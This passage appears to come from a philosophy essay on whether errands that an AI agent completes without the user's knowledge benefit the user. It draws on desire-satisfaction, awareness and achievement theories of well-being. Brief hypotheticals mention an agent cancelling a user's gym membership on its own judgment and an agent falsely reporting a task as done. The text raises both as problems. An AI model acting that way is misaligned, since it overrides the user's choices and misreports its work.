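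One way to avoid the problem is to ask what Maria would want if she knew more. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) describes an apparent consensus among defenders of desire theories that the desires that matter are those a person would have in other conditions, rather than the person's actual desires. In what Heathwood calls the informed desire theory, those conditions are full knowledge and vivid appreciation of the facts. Maria would presumably want to cancel the $12 subscription if somebody reminded her of it, and she would want to keep the newspaper if somebody asked her about it.

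This is a sensible guide for an agent interpreting an instruction, but a less convincing account of what benefits people. James Griffin objected that he might come to love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving him caviar now would not benefit him. Similarly, Maria might want a local museum to have her mother's sewing machine if she knew everything about the museum. But if she doesn't know the museum exists and has never cared where the sewing machine goes, sending it there doesn't seem to satisfy any desire she has.

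The difficulty matters more when a general instruction concerns something the user wants for its own sake. Suppose Maria had told the agent to find good homes for her mother's things, and the agent had thought of the archive. She would have had no specific desire for that archive to have the photographs, but she would have wanted them to have a good home. The archive's acceptance of the photographs would satisfy that desire, though she had not specified how.

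It is also unclear how far a single result satisfies a general desire. If Maria wants to have no unused subscriptions, and the agent cancels seven out of eight, she still doesn't have what she wants. On a strict reading of the simple theory, the seven cancellations don't benefit her. A desire theorist could reply that general desires can be satisfied by degrees. This requires a way to measure how much of a desire has been satisfied, but for something like subscriptions, the share that the agent cancelled is a reasonable measure. The theorist could instead reply that Maria wants each unused subscription gone, including any she has forgotten, but this implies that she has desires about things she couldn't name.

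### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

An agent may complete a task long after the user assigned it, when the user no longer wants the result. Suppose that from January to the end of March, Maria wants the archive to have the photographs, and her desire has strength 4. After that she no longer cares either way, but it doesn't occur to her to withdraw the instruction. The archive accepts the photographs on 1 June and keeps them.

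Philosophers who think satisfied desires benefit people at particular times have four main views of when this happens. On one, the time-of-desire view, people benefit while they have the desire, so Maria benefited from January to March. On another, the time-of-object view, they benefit while what they wanted is the case, so her benefit starts in June and lasts as long as the archive keeps the photographs.

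Eden Lin's asymmetrism combines the two. According to *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* (Forcehimes 2019), the benefit begins once the person has had the desire and its object has come about. It ends when neither the desire nor its object remains, or when the person dies. Maria therefore starts to benefit in June. Lin doesn't endorse the view, but thinks it is the best one for anyone who believes that people can benefit even when a desire and its object never overlap in time.

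According to concurrentism, people benefit from a desire only while they have it and it is satisfied. On this view, Maria never benefits, because she lost the desire two months before the archive accepted the photographs.

The amount of benefit also matters. According to what Forrester calls the standard benefit function, the amount by which a satisfied desire benefits someone at a given time equals the strength of the desire at that time:

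benefit at time t = strength of the desire at time t

Having no desire is the same as having a desire of strength zero, so under the rule Maria's benefit is zero from April onward. The rule is therefore incompatible with both the time-of-object view and asymmetrism, since on either view she starts to benefit in June.

The table compares this case with one in which Maria's desire for the archive to have the photographs stays at strength 4 all year. Each month of benefit at strength 4 counts as 4. The figures don't include how bad it is to want something and not have it.

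| View | Desire lapses after March | Desire lasts all year |
|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | January to March: 12 | January to December: 48 |
| Time of object | From June, but the rule gives 0 | June to December: 28 |
| Asymmetrism | From June, but the rule gives 0 | June to December: 28 |
| Concurrentism | Never: 0 | June to December: 28 |

If Maria keeps wanting what she asked for, then on all four views she benefits from June to December without knowing it. The views differ only on whether she also benefits in the earlier months. The choice between them matters much more if she stops wanting it.

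Forrester would keep the rule and reject the two views that conflict with it. The point of a desire theory is that what is good for people depends on what they care about, so it would be strange for Maria to benefit at a time when she doesn't care at all. A defender of asymmetrism could look for another rule, but Forcehimes argues that the obvious candidates give implausible results.

One candidate spreads a fixed total evenly over the whole period of benefit. If Maria's total is 4 and she lives for another 40 years while the archive keeps the photographs, she gains less than 0.01 a month. If a flood destroys them at the end of September, the same total is spread over only four months and she gains 1 in each, so the September flood would have made her June go better.

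Another candidate counts the full strength of the desire as a benefit for every unit of time. Maria would gain 1,920 over 40 years from something she cared about for three months. Forcehimes imagines a five-year-old who forms a very weak desire, of strength 1, that humans are not alone in the universe. If other beings exist and the child lives to 75, the benefit, counted by days, is more than 25,000. Asymmetrism doesn't require the desire to last, so the total would be just as large if the child lost interest the next day.

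The time-of-desire view fits the rule, but it implies that Maria's winter went better because of something that happened in June. Lukas seems to accept this sort of result, since he writes that his desire about people in the 29th century is already either satisfied or frustrated. Donald Bruckner defends it by pointing out that later events can determine what an earlier event was. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim dies, which may happen weeks later.

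Choo replies that someone whose tenure application will succeed next month doesn't have tenure yet. In the same way, Maria didn't yet have what she wanted in January. The reply is persuasive if she wanted the archive to have the photographs, since it didn't have them then. If she wanted it to be true that the archive would accept them in June, that was arguably already true in January. Forrester allows that the time-of-desire view and concurrentism are equivalent for dated desires of this kind. But people who give photographs to an archive usually want the archive to have them, rather than wanting something to be true about June.

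Choo himself treats desires about the past and the future differently. In one of his examples, Gary is 21 and wants to live in Japan. He later loses interest, and when he is 30 his company posts him there. Choo thinks this doesn't benefit Gary, and he would say the same about Maria. In another example, Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At 50 she takes up singing seriously and hopes she sang well back then. If she did, Choo thinks this benefits her now, although she doesn't know it.

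Maria would avoid this problem if she wanted the acceptance only on condition that she still cared when it came. Parfit called such desires conditional on their own persistence. When her interest lapsed, the condition would fail, so the acceptance would not satisfy her desire and none of the four views would count it as a benefit. Many desires about one's own future amusements are probably of this kind. A desire to do right by one's mother may not be, since Maria could want the photographs to be safe whatever she later came to feel. Choo gives the similar example of wanting to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he wants to then.

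Even so, the acceptance hardly seems to benefit Maria in June if she is completely indifferent to it. Of the four views, concurrentism fits this judgment best, and Choo's view leads to the same conclusion. But if her interest returns after ten years and the archive still has the photographs, she will again have something she wants, and all four views imply that she benefits from then on.

### Lapsed desires and desires that are out of mind

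Maria's desire lapses if she stops wanting the archive to have the photographs, but not if she only stops thinking about it. People don't stop loving their children when they fall asleep, and Maria doesn't have to stop caring about the photographs when she is busy at work.

The difference matters for unseen completions because people delegate tasks partly so they can stop thinking about them. If a desire counted only while it was on someone's mind, concurrentism would imply that Maria hardly benefits even in the year when her desire lasts, since she might think of the photographs for only a few minutes in August. It is more natural to say that she has wanted the same thing all along, as Forcehimes assumes when he describes a child whose desire about the universe lasts until death.

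A desire that someone isn't thinking about still shows in what they would do or feel. If someone mentioned the photographs in June, Maria might ask at once whether the archive had taken them and be upset to learn that it hadn't. If the desire had lapsed, she might remember the plan but not care. Heathwood's distinction also applies here, since she might say she still wants the archive to have them because that seems the proper answer, without feeling any attraction to the idea.

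The test is imperfect because a question can create a desire as well as reveal one. Maria may have stopped caring in March and started again when a friend asked about her mother. To an observer, it would look as if she had cared all along.

An agent working from her January instruction has even less information, because the instruction is the same whether she has lost the desire or just isn't thinking about it. This hardly matters for the electricity bill, since she will still need electricity whether or not she thinks about it. But sending the photographs to the archive may not benefit her at all if she no longer wants them sent.

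## Theories on which a person must be aware of the result

Under concurrentism, Maria benefits from June onward if she still wants the archive to have the photographs, even though she never hears that it took them. Forrester accepts concurrentism but adds that Maria must also be aware that she has what she wants.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* uses a case of delegation as its main example. An author living under a repressive regime has worked on a manuscript for years, and wants above all for others in his field to read it. He gives it to a confidant, who smuggles it abroad and publishes it there. Readers admire it, but the author never hears about this.

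Forrester thinks the publication doesn't benefit the author. He admits that intuition alone can't settle the matter, but he argues that anyone who thinks Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery should say the same about the author. The restriction to desires about one's own life can't explain both cases, because the author's desire is about his own life. But in both cases, the man doesn't know he got what he wanted. And Parfit would seem better off if he later learned of the recovery, although it would be no more about his life than before.

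A desire theorist can answer that the author did benefit. Suppose the confidant had panicked at the border and burned the manuscript. The author's experiences would have been the same, and he isn't well off in either case, but his work would never have reached the people he wrote it for. Many people would think his life went better for him if it did reach them, though that judgment may come partly from the value of achievement rather than from the satisfied desire. Someone who shares the judgment doesn't need a single explanation of both cases, because on their view only Parfit fails to benefit.

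The theorist can add that people don't always recognise what is good for them. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, imagines John, who thinks nothing can benefit him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets some ordinary thing he wanted, he says it does nothing for him, and a desire theorist will say he is mistaken. This example supports the reply only a little, because John knows he got what he wanted and is wrong only about whether it was good for him, while the author doesn't know what happened at all.

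### Belief, awareness and the wish to know

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) holds that well-being consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. A person benefits if they want something to be the case for its own sake and believe at the same time that it is. The benefit equals the strength of the desire. If they believe it isn't the case, they are worse off by the same amount, and if they have no belief either way, the desire doesn't affect their well-being. The belief doesn't have to be true. Heathwood regards this as a form of hedonism as well as a desire theory, because he thinks that being pleased about something is the same as wanting it and believing one has it.

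Forrester thinks a person benefits only if three conditions hold at the same time: they want something to be the case, it is the case, and they are aware that they have what they want. He takes awareness to be conscious knowledge, so nobody can be aware of something false. He leaves open whether these conditions are enough, since some desires may be too malicious or pointless to count.

In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) keeps the simple theory and rejects any awareness requirement. He points out that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have it. Parfit wants the stranger to recover and presumably also wants to know whether the stranger did. The recovery satisfies the first desire but leaves the second frustrated, so Parfit gains less than he would if he heard the news. Yu suggests that people mistake this small benefit for no benefit, and he could say the same about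 the author.

Suppose Maria's desire for the archive to have the photographs has strength 4, and her desire to know whether it has them has strength 3. The table shows what each view implies at a given time. For simplicity, it includes the desire to know only in Yu's column and treats Forrester's conditions as enough for a benefit.

| What happens | Believed satisfaction (Heathwood) | Awareness (Forrester) | Desire to know (Yu) |
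|---|---|---|---|
| The archive accepts, and Maria knows | 4 | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| The archive accepts, and Maria has no opinion | 0 | No benefit | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| The archive accepts, but Maria thinks it refused | −4 | No benefit | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| The archive refuses, but Maria thinks it accepted | 4 | No benefit | −4 − 3 = −7 |

If the archive refused and Maria knew, Yu's total would be −4 + 3 = −1. So the acceptance improves her life by 8 whether or not she hears about it, as on the simple theory. Knowing adds another 6, whether the news is good or bad.

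### False reports and lucky guesses

The last row of the table is awkward for Heathwood. On his theory, an agent that never contacts the archive but tells Maria that the archive has accepted the photographs benefits her as much as an agent that gets them accepted and tells her, as long as she believes the message. It also benefits her more than an agent that gets them accepted and says nothing.

Forrester raises two objections of this kind. Nozick's machine could make people believe that all their desires were satisfied, so on Heathwood's view it would give them excellent lives. The view also implies that when deceiving oneself is easier than getting what one wants, self-deception would be the quicker way to become better off. Forrester calls the result "ersatz well-being".

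Heathwood accepts that a deceived person can have a high level of well-being. He thinks such lives seem bad because people also judge lives by other standards, such as dignity, virtue and achievement. He could say that the lying agent wronged Maria without making her life go worse. On self-deception, a defender could reply that Maria wants the photographs to be in the archive, and fooling herself wouldn't put them there. A theory of well-being doesn't have to say that people should pursue only their own well-being.

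For readers who still think that deception makes a life worse, Heathwood describes a version on which a satisfied desire counts for more when the person's belief is true. This would make the honest agent better for Maria than the lying one. It would not count publication as a benefit to the author, who has no belief that anyone published his book.

Forrester requires knowledge of the result, because he thinks a true belief isn't enough. If Maria convinced herself without evidence that the archive had accepted the photographs, and happened to be right, her wishful thinking would not have improved her life. Knowledge needs the right kind of causal connection between the fact and the belief.

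Both views have trouble with people who have no opinion about whether they have what they want. Yu imagines two businessmen who want love and respect but suspend judgment about whether they have it, when only one does. His life seems better, but neither Heathwood nor Forrester can say so on the basis of this desire, because neither businessman believes he has what he wants. Some of the intuition may come from the practical advantages of being loved, but even without those, it is hard to think the two lives are equally good.

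Undiscovered betrayal raises the same problem. Heathwood later acknowledged that a theory requiring awareness fails if a spouse's secret affair harms someone who never finds out. A defender could require awareness only for benefits, but would then need to explain why harms are different.

Forrester also uses examples to support an awareness requirement. In one, Ann and Beth are twins with the same desires, and both want their town to refurbish its park. The town is refurbishing it, but only Ann knows. Forrester thinks that Ann is better off than Beth, and that only an awareness requirement can explain why. However, the comparison shows at most that knowing is better than not knowing. To find out whether the work benefits Beth at all, one would have to compare her with how she would fare if the town had left the park to decay.

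He also imagines someone who has everything they want but believes they have none of it, and is miserable every day. The simple theory seems to imply that this person is perfectly well off. But Heathwood argues that misery involves frustrated desires, such as the desire to be doing or feeling something else. If so, a miserable person can't have everything they want, and the simple theory can explain why their life goes badly without requiring awareness.

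### The regress of desires to know

Forrester thinks a wish to know can't replace the awareness requirement. He imagines two copies of Parfit, each in his own universe and each wanting the number of atoms in it to be prime. The number is prime in one universe and not in the other, and neither man ever finds out. If each has a desire of strength 10 that the number be prime and a desire of strength 1 to know whether it is, Yu's view gives 10 − 1 = 9 for one man and −10 − 1 = −11 for the other. Forrester finds it absurd that one life could go so much better than the other.

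If the strengths are reversed, the totals are −9 and −11, which look more alike. Forrester concludes that Yu's explanation works only when people's desire to know is much stronger than their desire for the thing itself, which is rarely true. Yu concedes much of this. He says that someone may care far more about whether people flourish centuries from now than about knowing whether they will, and that his view then implies a large benefit. He doesn't claim to have fully solved the problem.

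The atoms may be a poor test, because it is hard to imagine really caring about them. The author, by contrast, spent years on his book. If his desire for people to read it has strength 10, a gap of 20 between the life in which they read it and the life in which the confidant burns it is less absurd.

Forrester's other objection is a dilemma. If every desire must come with a desire to know that it is satisfied, then that desire to know must come with another, and so on without end. Maria would have infinitely many desires about the photographs, and nearly all of her well-being would depend on what she knew about her own mind. If each desire were instead much weaker than the one before, Forrester thinks the desires to know would be too weak to explain why Parfit seems to gain nothing.

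That last step is too quick. If each desire were half as strong as the one before, Maria's desire of strength 4 would bring desires to know of strength 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Together these add up to 4:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

It is very doubtful that anyone has such an endless series of desires, which would exactly cancel the benefit if an unseen acceptance frustrated all of them. Yu doesn't need anyone to have one, because he says only that people usually want to know. Maria may want to know whether the archive has the photographs without also wanting to know that she knows.

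On the other side of the dilemma, some creatures might have desires without ever wanting to know whether they are satisfied. Forrester's example is a dog that wants its owner to be home. The owner is home, but hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know whether its owner is home, yet it seems to benefit only when it discovers its owner. A desire theorist could reply that the dog wants its owner's company, which it doesn't have while the owner is hiding.

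### Paying to know and being paid to forget

Forrester also appeals to what it is rational to pay for. If satisfied desires benefit people only once they are aware that the desires are satisfied, it makes sense to spend time or money on finding out, or to buy insurance against forgetting. But he thinks someone who rejects the awareness requirement should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all their desires are satisfied, a deal almost nobody would take.

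One reason to refuse the dollar is that knowledge is useful. If Maria forgot that the electricity bill was paid, she might pay another $90 or lie awake worrying. A fair test would have to remove these effects. Suppose she would forget that the archive had the photographs, but her mood and decisions would be the same as if she remembered. If she still refused the dollar, it would most likely be because she wants to know where the photographs are. If she didn't want to know, taking the dollar would seem reasonable.

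People also pay for news they expect to be bad. The family of a missing man may hire an investigator even when they are almost sure that he is dead. The awareness requirement gives them no reason to do so, because it implies that awareness creates a benefit only when the desire is satisfied. Yu observes that people want to know whether they have what they want even when they suspect they don't and expect no pleasure from finding out. A wish to know explains why people pay for both good and bad news, so their willingness to pay is better evidence for Yu's view than for Forrester's.

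Many people delegate tasks because they don't want to think about them, and some would pay to hear less about them. Suppose a widower, Henry, wants his late wife's clothes to go to people who will wear them. He wants this for its own sake, but he can't bear to deal with the clothes, so he gives the task to an agent and tells it never to mention them again. The agent gives the clothes to people who wear them.

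Forrester can accept that silence is better for Henry overall if hearing about the clothes would hurt him more than the benefit was worth. But if Henry doesn't know what happened, Forrester has to say that Henry gains nothing directly from anyone wearing them, and that an agent that quietly threw them away would have been just as good for him. This seems wrong, because Henry asked for a use for the clothes and silence, and only the agent that put the clothes to use gave him both.

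Yu's view fits Henry better. If his desire about the clothes has strength 4 and his desire not to know has strength 2, an unseen completion gives him a benefit of 6. With the same desire about the clothes, someone indifferent to knowing would get 4, and someone who wanted to know with strength 3 would get 1. Heathwood would say that Henry benefits as long as he believes the clothes found a use, even if they are in a landfill.

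Yu considers it unusual not to want to know the result, and says he has trouble imagining a realistic example. Delegation provides many examples, since a user may want news about a task only if something goes wrong. Yu accepts that desires can be conditional in this way, and that such a desire is cancelled rather than frustrated when its condition isn't met. So if the task succeeds, the lack of news doesn't reduce the benefit to the user.

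### How specific awareness must be

Henry might know that his agent is reliable, and so know in a general way that someone is wearing the clothes. Whether this is enough for Forrester depends on how Henry's knowledge matches what he wants.

Forrester uses the example of Lois Lane, who wants to kiss Superman and wants just as strongly not to kiss Clark Kent. She kisses Superman, not knowing that he is Kent. Forrester says that she is well off at first and becomes worse off when she learns who he is. The kiss is the same event, but she now knows it under a different description. He concludes that a person benefits only if they are aware of the thing under the same description as they desire it. On this view, Maria would gain nothing from reading in the agent's log that the archive had accepted "item 2291" if she didn't realise that the item was her mother's photographs.

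The same rule applies to general knowledge. Suppose Maria hates owing money and wants, for its own sake, to have her bills paid. If she knows that her bills are being paid, her knowledge matches her desire, and she can benefit without knowing anything about March. But suppose she particularly wants the March bill paid, because she quarrelled with the electricity company that month. She can know that her bills are being paid without being aware that the March bill was. She could work it out, but Forrester points out that people sometimes know the premises and fail to draw the conclusion, perhaps because they are distracted. Until Maria concludes that the March bill was paid, she doesn't benefit from that payment in particular.

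It is also unclear whether trust in a reliable agent amounts to knowledge. In early April, Maria believes the agent paid the March bill because of its past record. She would believe this even if the payment had failed, so her belief seems to lack the causal connection that Forrester requires. He also objects to beliefs that aren't reliable enough, but Maria's belief does better by that standard because a good agent would rarely fail to pay. By May she has more evidence, because the company would have sent a reminder if nobody had paid.

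A general belief can be more likely to be false than a specific one. If the agent succeeds with 99% of payments and failures are independent, Maria can be 99% confident that it paid the March bill, but only about 89% confident (0.99¹²) that it paid all twelve. The difference matters if she wants every bill paid on time, but one failure hardly matters if she only wants her bills paid as a rule.

The agent's reliability helps Maria much less with the photographs. She may know that her agent always sends the messages she asks for, but the archive decides whether to accept the photographs, and she would hear nothing either way. The author is in a similar position, since he may know that his confidant keeps promises without knowing whether anybody abroad admired the book. Henry could be better placed if it is easy to find new owners for clothes and his agent is known to finish such jobs. He may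 then know that everything he wanted to bring about has happened, even without knowing who wears the blue coat, and Forrester could accept that Henry benefits.

Another difficulty is that Forrester requires conscious awareness. Taken literally, this means that even if Maria gets a message in June, she benefits only while she is thinking about the acceptance, which might be a few minutes a month. As noted earlier, she would keep her desire while thinking about other things, but she still wouldn't be consciously aware of the acceptance at those times. Forrester could also count knowledge that she is able to bring to mind, but he would then need another way to exclude beings without consciousness, such as advanced computers. He thinks they might know things but can't be well or badly off, and he chose awareness over mere knowledge partly to exclude them.

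In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that if satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, there are good reasons to think that some individuals with no capacity for consciousness have well-being.

### When the news comes too late

The person has to become aware of the result while they still want it and still have it. Forrester gives the example of someone who wants a friend to get a promotion. The friend gets it but doesn't mention it. The two then fall out so badly that the person no longer wants the friend to have it, and only much later do they hear the news. Forrester thinks the promotion never benefits this person, because they learn of it only after they have stopped wanting it.

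A digest, which groups many results and arrives at a set time, can fail in the same way. Suppose the archive accepts the photographs on 1 June, and Maria reads about it in a digest on 1 December. As before, each month of benefit at strength 4 counts as 4. The table compares the digest with a message sent in June, on the assumption that Maria remains aware of the result after she reads the news.

| Case | Maria wants it | The archive has them | Maria hears | Benefit during the year |
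|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate message | All year | From June | 1 June | June to December: 28 |
| Digest | All year | From June | 1 December | December: 4 |
| Digest after the desire lapses | Until the end of August | From June | 1 December | None |
| Digest after a flood | All year | June to September | 1 December | None |

In the third case, Maria learns in December about something that no longer matters to her. In the fourth, a flood destroys the photographs at the end of September, so she can learn from the digest only that the archive used to have them. She can't be aware that it has them, because it no longer does. In both cases, she had what she wanted during the summer but didn't know it.

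The flood case depends on exactly what Maria wants. If by December she wants the archive to have once shown her mother's photographs to visitors, the flood hasn't changed that, and the digest can make her aware of it. Heathwood notes that people can often be aware that desires about the past are satisfied, but can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. This point doesn't help in the third case, because by December Maria has no relevant desire about the past or the present.

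Heathwood's earlier view gives digests a smaller role. If Maria has assumed since June that the archive has the photographs, she has been benefiting since June, and a digest confirming this adds to the benefit only if it makes her more confident. He suggests that the strength of a belief might affect the size of the benefit. If a full benefit of 4 were multiplied by her confidence, going from 50% to 100% would raise her benefit from 2 to 4. For someone who had assumed the archive didn't have the photographs, the same digest would turn −4 into 4.

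Forrester thinks timing matters only if the person will eventually know. He imagines that he could satisfy a friend's desire either while she has it or at some other time, and that she will never find out either way. He sees no reason to prefer one time to the other, since she could never complain. But people can't complain about a secret theft either, and it may still be bad for them. If the author's confidant could publish the book now or wait until the author had stopped caring, publishing it now would seem more loyal, even if the author could never find out.

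## Achievement, knowledge and control over one's own affairs

The author whose confidant smuggled his book abroad had his desire satisfied, and if readers admire the book, he has also achieved something. Many objective lists include achievement, along with knowledge and autonomy (control over one's own life).

On such a theory, an agent can complete a task perfectly and still deprive the user of something they would have gained by doing it themselves. How much they lose depends on what they would have done without the agent. Maria used to do only one of her five tasks, paying the electricity bill, but the agent may also have ended the chance that she would one day deal with her mother's photographs herself.

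### Whether the agent's success is also the user's

Keller (2004) distinguishes several views about why it is good to achieve one's goals. On the instrumental view, success benefits people only if what they were aiming at would have benefited them anyway. For example, a hedonist can say that it is good for someone to reach their goal of living a happy life, but not their goal of eating gravel. On the restricted view, success is also good in itself if the goal is of the right sort or the person formed it in the right way. According to Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007), Keller himself holds that success benefits people whatever their goals are, even if the goal is to eat gravel.

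People can get what they aimed for without achieving it. Portmore describes someone who founds a company to get rich, goes bankrupt and then inherits millions from an uncle. The riches are a windfall, because the founder's efforts did nothing to produce them. To achieve a goal, a person must intend to bring it about through their own efforts, and those efforts must contribute to the result.

By this standard, Maria achieved something when the archive accepted the photographs, because it would never have received them if she hadn't given the agent the task. But Keller also holds that an achievement benefits people more when they put more productive effort into it. Giving the agent the task took Maria perhaps two minutes. A daughter who spent 30 hours sorting and labelling the same photographs would have put in 900 times as much effort.

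One of Portmore's examples closely resembles delegation. Abe and Bert want the same thing equally badly. Abe has good reason to believe that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on his TV remote once this evening. Bert has equally good reason to believe that he must press one for an hour a day over the next year. Both do what they think is necessary. If they succeed, their success seems to improve Bert's life more than Abe's.

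Portmore thinks this is because Bert has sacrificed more, not because he has worked harder. On his view, the archive's acceptance would be worth more as an achievement to a daughter who gave up weekends she badly needed than to one who loved every hour with the photographs. On either explanation, Maria, like Abe, has little to gain from success as an achievement and little to lose if the archive says no.

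Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the summit by helicopter hardly is. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Bradford explains the value of difficulty through perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good for people. She counts the will among these capacities and argues that difficult activities exercise it extensively.

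Like the helicopter passenger who gets the same view as the climber, Maria gets her result too easily for it to count as an achievement. She meets two other proposed requirements. *Succeeding competently* (von Kriegstein, 2020) proposes that people reach a goal competently only if their actions make success likely, and choosing a reliable agent makes it very likely that the electricity company gets its money. Epoché Magazine quotes a further requirement from Bradford's book, that achievers know what they are doing and have the right sort of understanding of the final product. Maria understands what a paid bill is.

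None of these conditions seems to require that people hear about their success. The author qualifies because writing the book was difficult and he did it well. Most unseen completions fail to be the user's achievements because the user did so little, not because the user doesn't know about them.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, apply similar ideas to paid work. They assess a person's achievement by the value of what they produced, their causal contribution, how much effort they committed and how voluntary that commitment was. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three because it leaves many people with less valuable tasks, severs the causal connection between workers and the product, and saves effort. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to their article, accepts that automation threatens achievement but argues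 that talk of "gaps" rests on conceptual ambiguities.

People who plan work for machines to carry out, such as engineers who design a car that robots build, are a partial exception. But even they can lose credit for the details. AlphaGo's programmers built a system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but Danaher and Nyholm argue that the programmers weren't responsible for its particular winning moves. A user who sets a goal and leaves the rest to an agent contributes less than those programmers did.

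### A bill, a negotiation and a family archive

Paying a bill is usually a small achievement, since the only hard part for most people is remembering to do it. But for someone with severe depression, paying every bill on time for a year could be a real achievement because it is so difficult, as tying shoelaces is for someone with one arm. Such a person might need the agent more than anyone, but using it could also deprive them of that achievement.

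A hard negotiation leaves more room for achievement. Suppose a hospital charges Tom $9,000 and, after two months of letters, agrees to accept $4,000. If Tom noticed that the hospital had charged him twice for a scan, found out what other hospitals charge and decided which offers to refuse, the reduction is largely his achievement, even if an agent wrote the letters. If he just typed "get this lowered" and forgot about it, he still saves $5,000 but achieves about as much as Maria did with her internet plan.

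*The Competition Account of Achievement‐Value* measures difficulty by how hard others would have to work to compete, not by how hard the achiever worked. If that is right, agents could make even negotiating by hand less of an achievement, because anyone with a good agent could match Tom's result by typing a sentence. Lee Sedol seems to have felt something similar when he retired in 2019, saying that he would no longer be at the top even if he became number one. On Bradford's account, by contrast, the existence of helicopters doesn't make climbing a mountain less of an achievement.

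Sorting the family photographs may be worth more to Maria than having them sorted. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) discusses an approach on which it is good for people to realise the goals, activities and relationships they strongly identify with, and a life well lived must be active and engaged. If Maria had sorted the photographs herself, she might have phoned her aunt to ask who was standing beside her mother outside the bakery. When an agent gets the same photographs into the same archive, she loses that reason to call. She could instead do the sorting and delegate only the correspondence with the archive.

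### Making room for worthier achievements

One reply is that people delegate chores to make time for better things. Bradford's account supports this. She accepts that washing all one's clothes in a basin would be an achievement, because it would be difficult, but she thinks people have more reason to pursue other achievements, such as raising a family. Danaher and Nyholm add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement.

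The reply works only if people use the saved time for something better. Maria saves an hour a year, which is too little to make much progress on the piano. Someone who saves five hours a week could learn to play it, but might equally spend the time answering work emails. A user who delegates a difficult task is fairly certain to lose the achievement of doing it, while any gain depends on how they spend the time.

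Bradford also points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, which suggests that they value some difficult activities for their own sake. Whether a chore is worth handing over can therefore depend on the person. RAND's *In Defense of Drudgery* (2025) argues that removing drudgery can sometimes stifle innovation, but its examples are coding and repetitive research tasks, so the argument probably applies less to chores such as paying an electricity bill.

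### Knowing how one's own affairs stand

Perfectionists can explain the value of knowledge much as they explain the value of achievement, since gaining knowledge exercises the capacity to reason. *The Elements of Well-Being* counts knowledge as good only when it concerns important matters, which excludes most of what an agent records. For example, not knowing what time the March payment went through hardly makes Maria's life worse.

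Maria's understanding of her own situation is more important. It includes knowing roughly what she earns and owes, which contracts she has and what happened to her mother's photographs. People rely on this understanding when they decide whether they can afford to move house or stop working, so it is useful even if it isn't good in itself. Hers is now partly out of date. She may still think her internet plan costs $70 a month, and she doesn't know that the archive has the photographs.

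The agent's log contains both facts, but she has never opened it, so she hasn't learned either from it. To know that the archive has the photographs, she would at least have to believe it. Von Kriegstein (2024) observes that knowledge, like achievement, requires success, so opening the log wouldn't be enough if she misread the entry.

Maria has never used the log and doesn't know whether it contains an answer from the archive. Someone might object that people claim to know a friend's phone number when it is only stored in their phone, but those people have usually saved or dialled the number themselves and know it is there.

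An unread log does let her find out what the agent did. If the internet company goes back to charging $70 and she notices, she can use the log to show that it agreed to $58. This benefit is instrumental, and she may never need it.

An objective-list theorist can regard Maria's ignorance as a loss without holding that she must know about a result to benefit from it. The acceptance could be good for her even if it is bad for her not to know about it, and the theorist would have to weigh the benefit against the loss.

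### Control over ends, limits and steps

A user can control an agent's ends by deciding what it should bring about, its limits by deciding what it may spend, change or disclose, and its steps by directing or approving each action. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the user supplies the end goal and the constraints, and the system works out the means. Its example is a driverless taxi, which could never serve the public efficiently if passengers had to specify every action.

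A passenger who gives up control over how they get to the station loses little autonomy, because they chose to go there. Giving up control over goals is more serious, and it can happen by accident. If Maria goes to a gym twice a year and the agent cancels her membership because it seems unused, the agent has made a decision for her about how she wants to live.

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) worries about this kind of change on a large scale. He argues that when automated systems constantly frame people's choices, people's priorities come less and less from themselves, and he calls the result a kind of "autocomplete for life". He also discusses employees whose company enrols them in a pension plan by default. They are free to leave, but some stay only because they have never looked at the form. Maria is likewise free to overrule her agent, but she would first have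 to spend an evening reading the log to find out which decisions she might want to change.

Koralus also gives a reason to delegate more. People in modern life have more options but also more questions to answer, and because their attention is limited, they can become too overwhelmed to act effectively. If they then refuse help from systems that are much better at choosing how to reach a goal, they could lose faith in their ability to act at all.

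Delegating chores to an agent can give people more practical freedom. The executive coach whose agent got $250 back for her had always had a right to refunds, but she didn't use it until she could delegate the returns. The benefit could be much larger for someone who is ill or can't read the language of the forms. Letting an agent control the steps gives such people more control over what they achieve. They may also depend less on relatives, though more on the company that runs the agent.

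This is a strong case for delegating chores, since few people care about directing each step of a bill payment. It is weaker when people work out what they want by taking the steps themselves. A man who clears his late father's house room by room may discover only while doing it which things he wants to keep. Chai and Railton describe action as a way of learning, because its results can differ from what the person expected. If an agent clears the house from a list the man wrote beforehand, it follows his original wishes, but he never finds out whether sorting the rooms himself would have changed them.

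### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes five conditions under which delegating to an AI system remains compatible with human agency. The table applies them to Maria.

| Condition | What it requires | Maria's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Users decide what to delegate and can withdraw permission | Met: she set all five tasks and can stop them |
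| Bounded scope | The agent's authority has clear limits | Mostly met, but "whatever she does not use" is vague |
| Intelligible oversight | Users can reconstruct what the agent did and why | Met if the log is clear, though she never reads it |
| Contestability | Users can interrupt, revise or refuse what the agent does | Partly met: some results are hard to undo |
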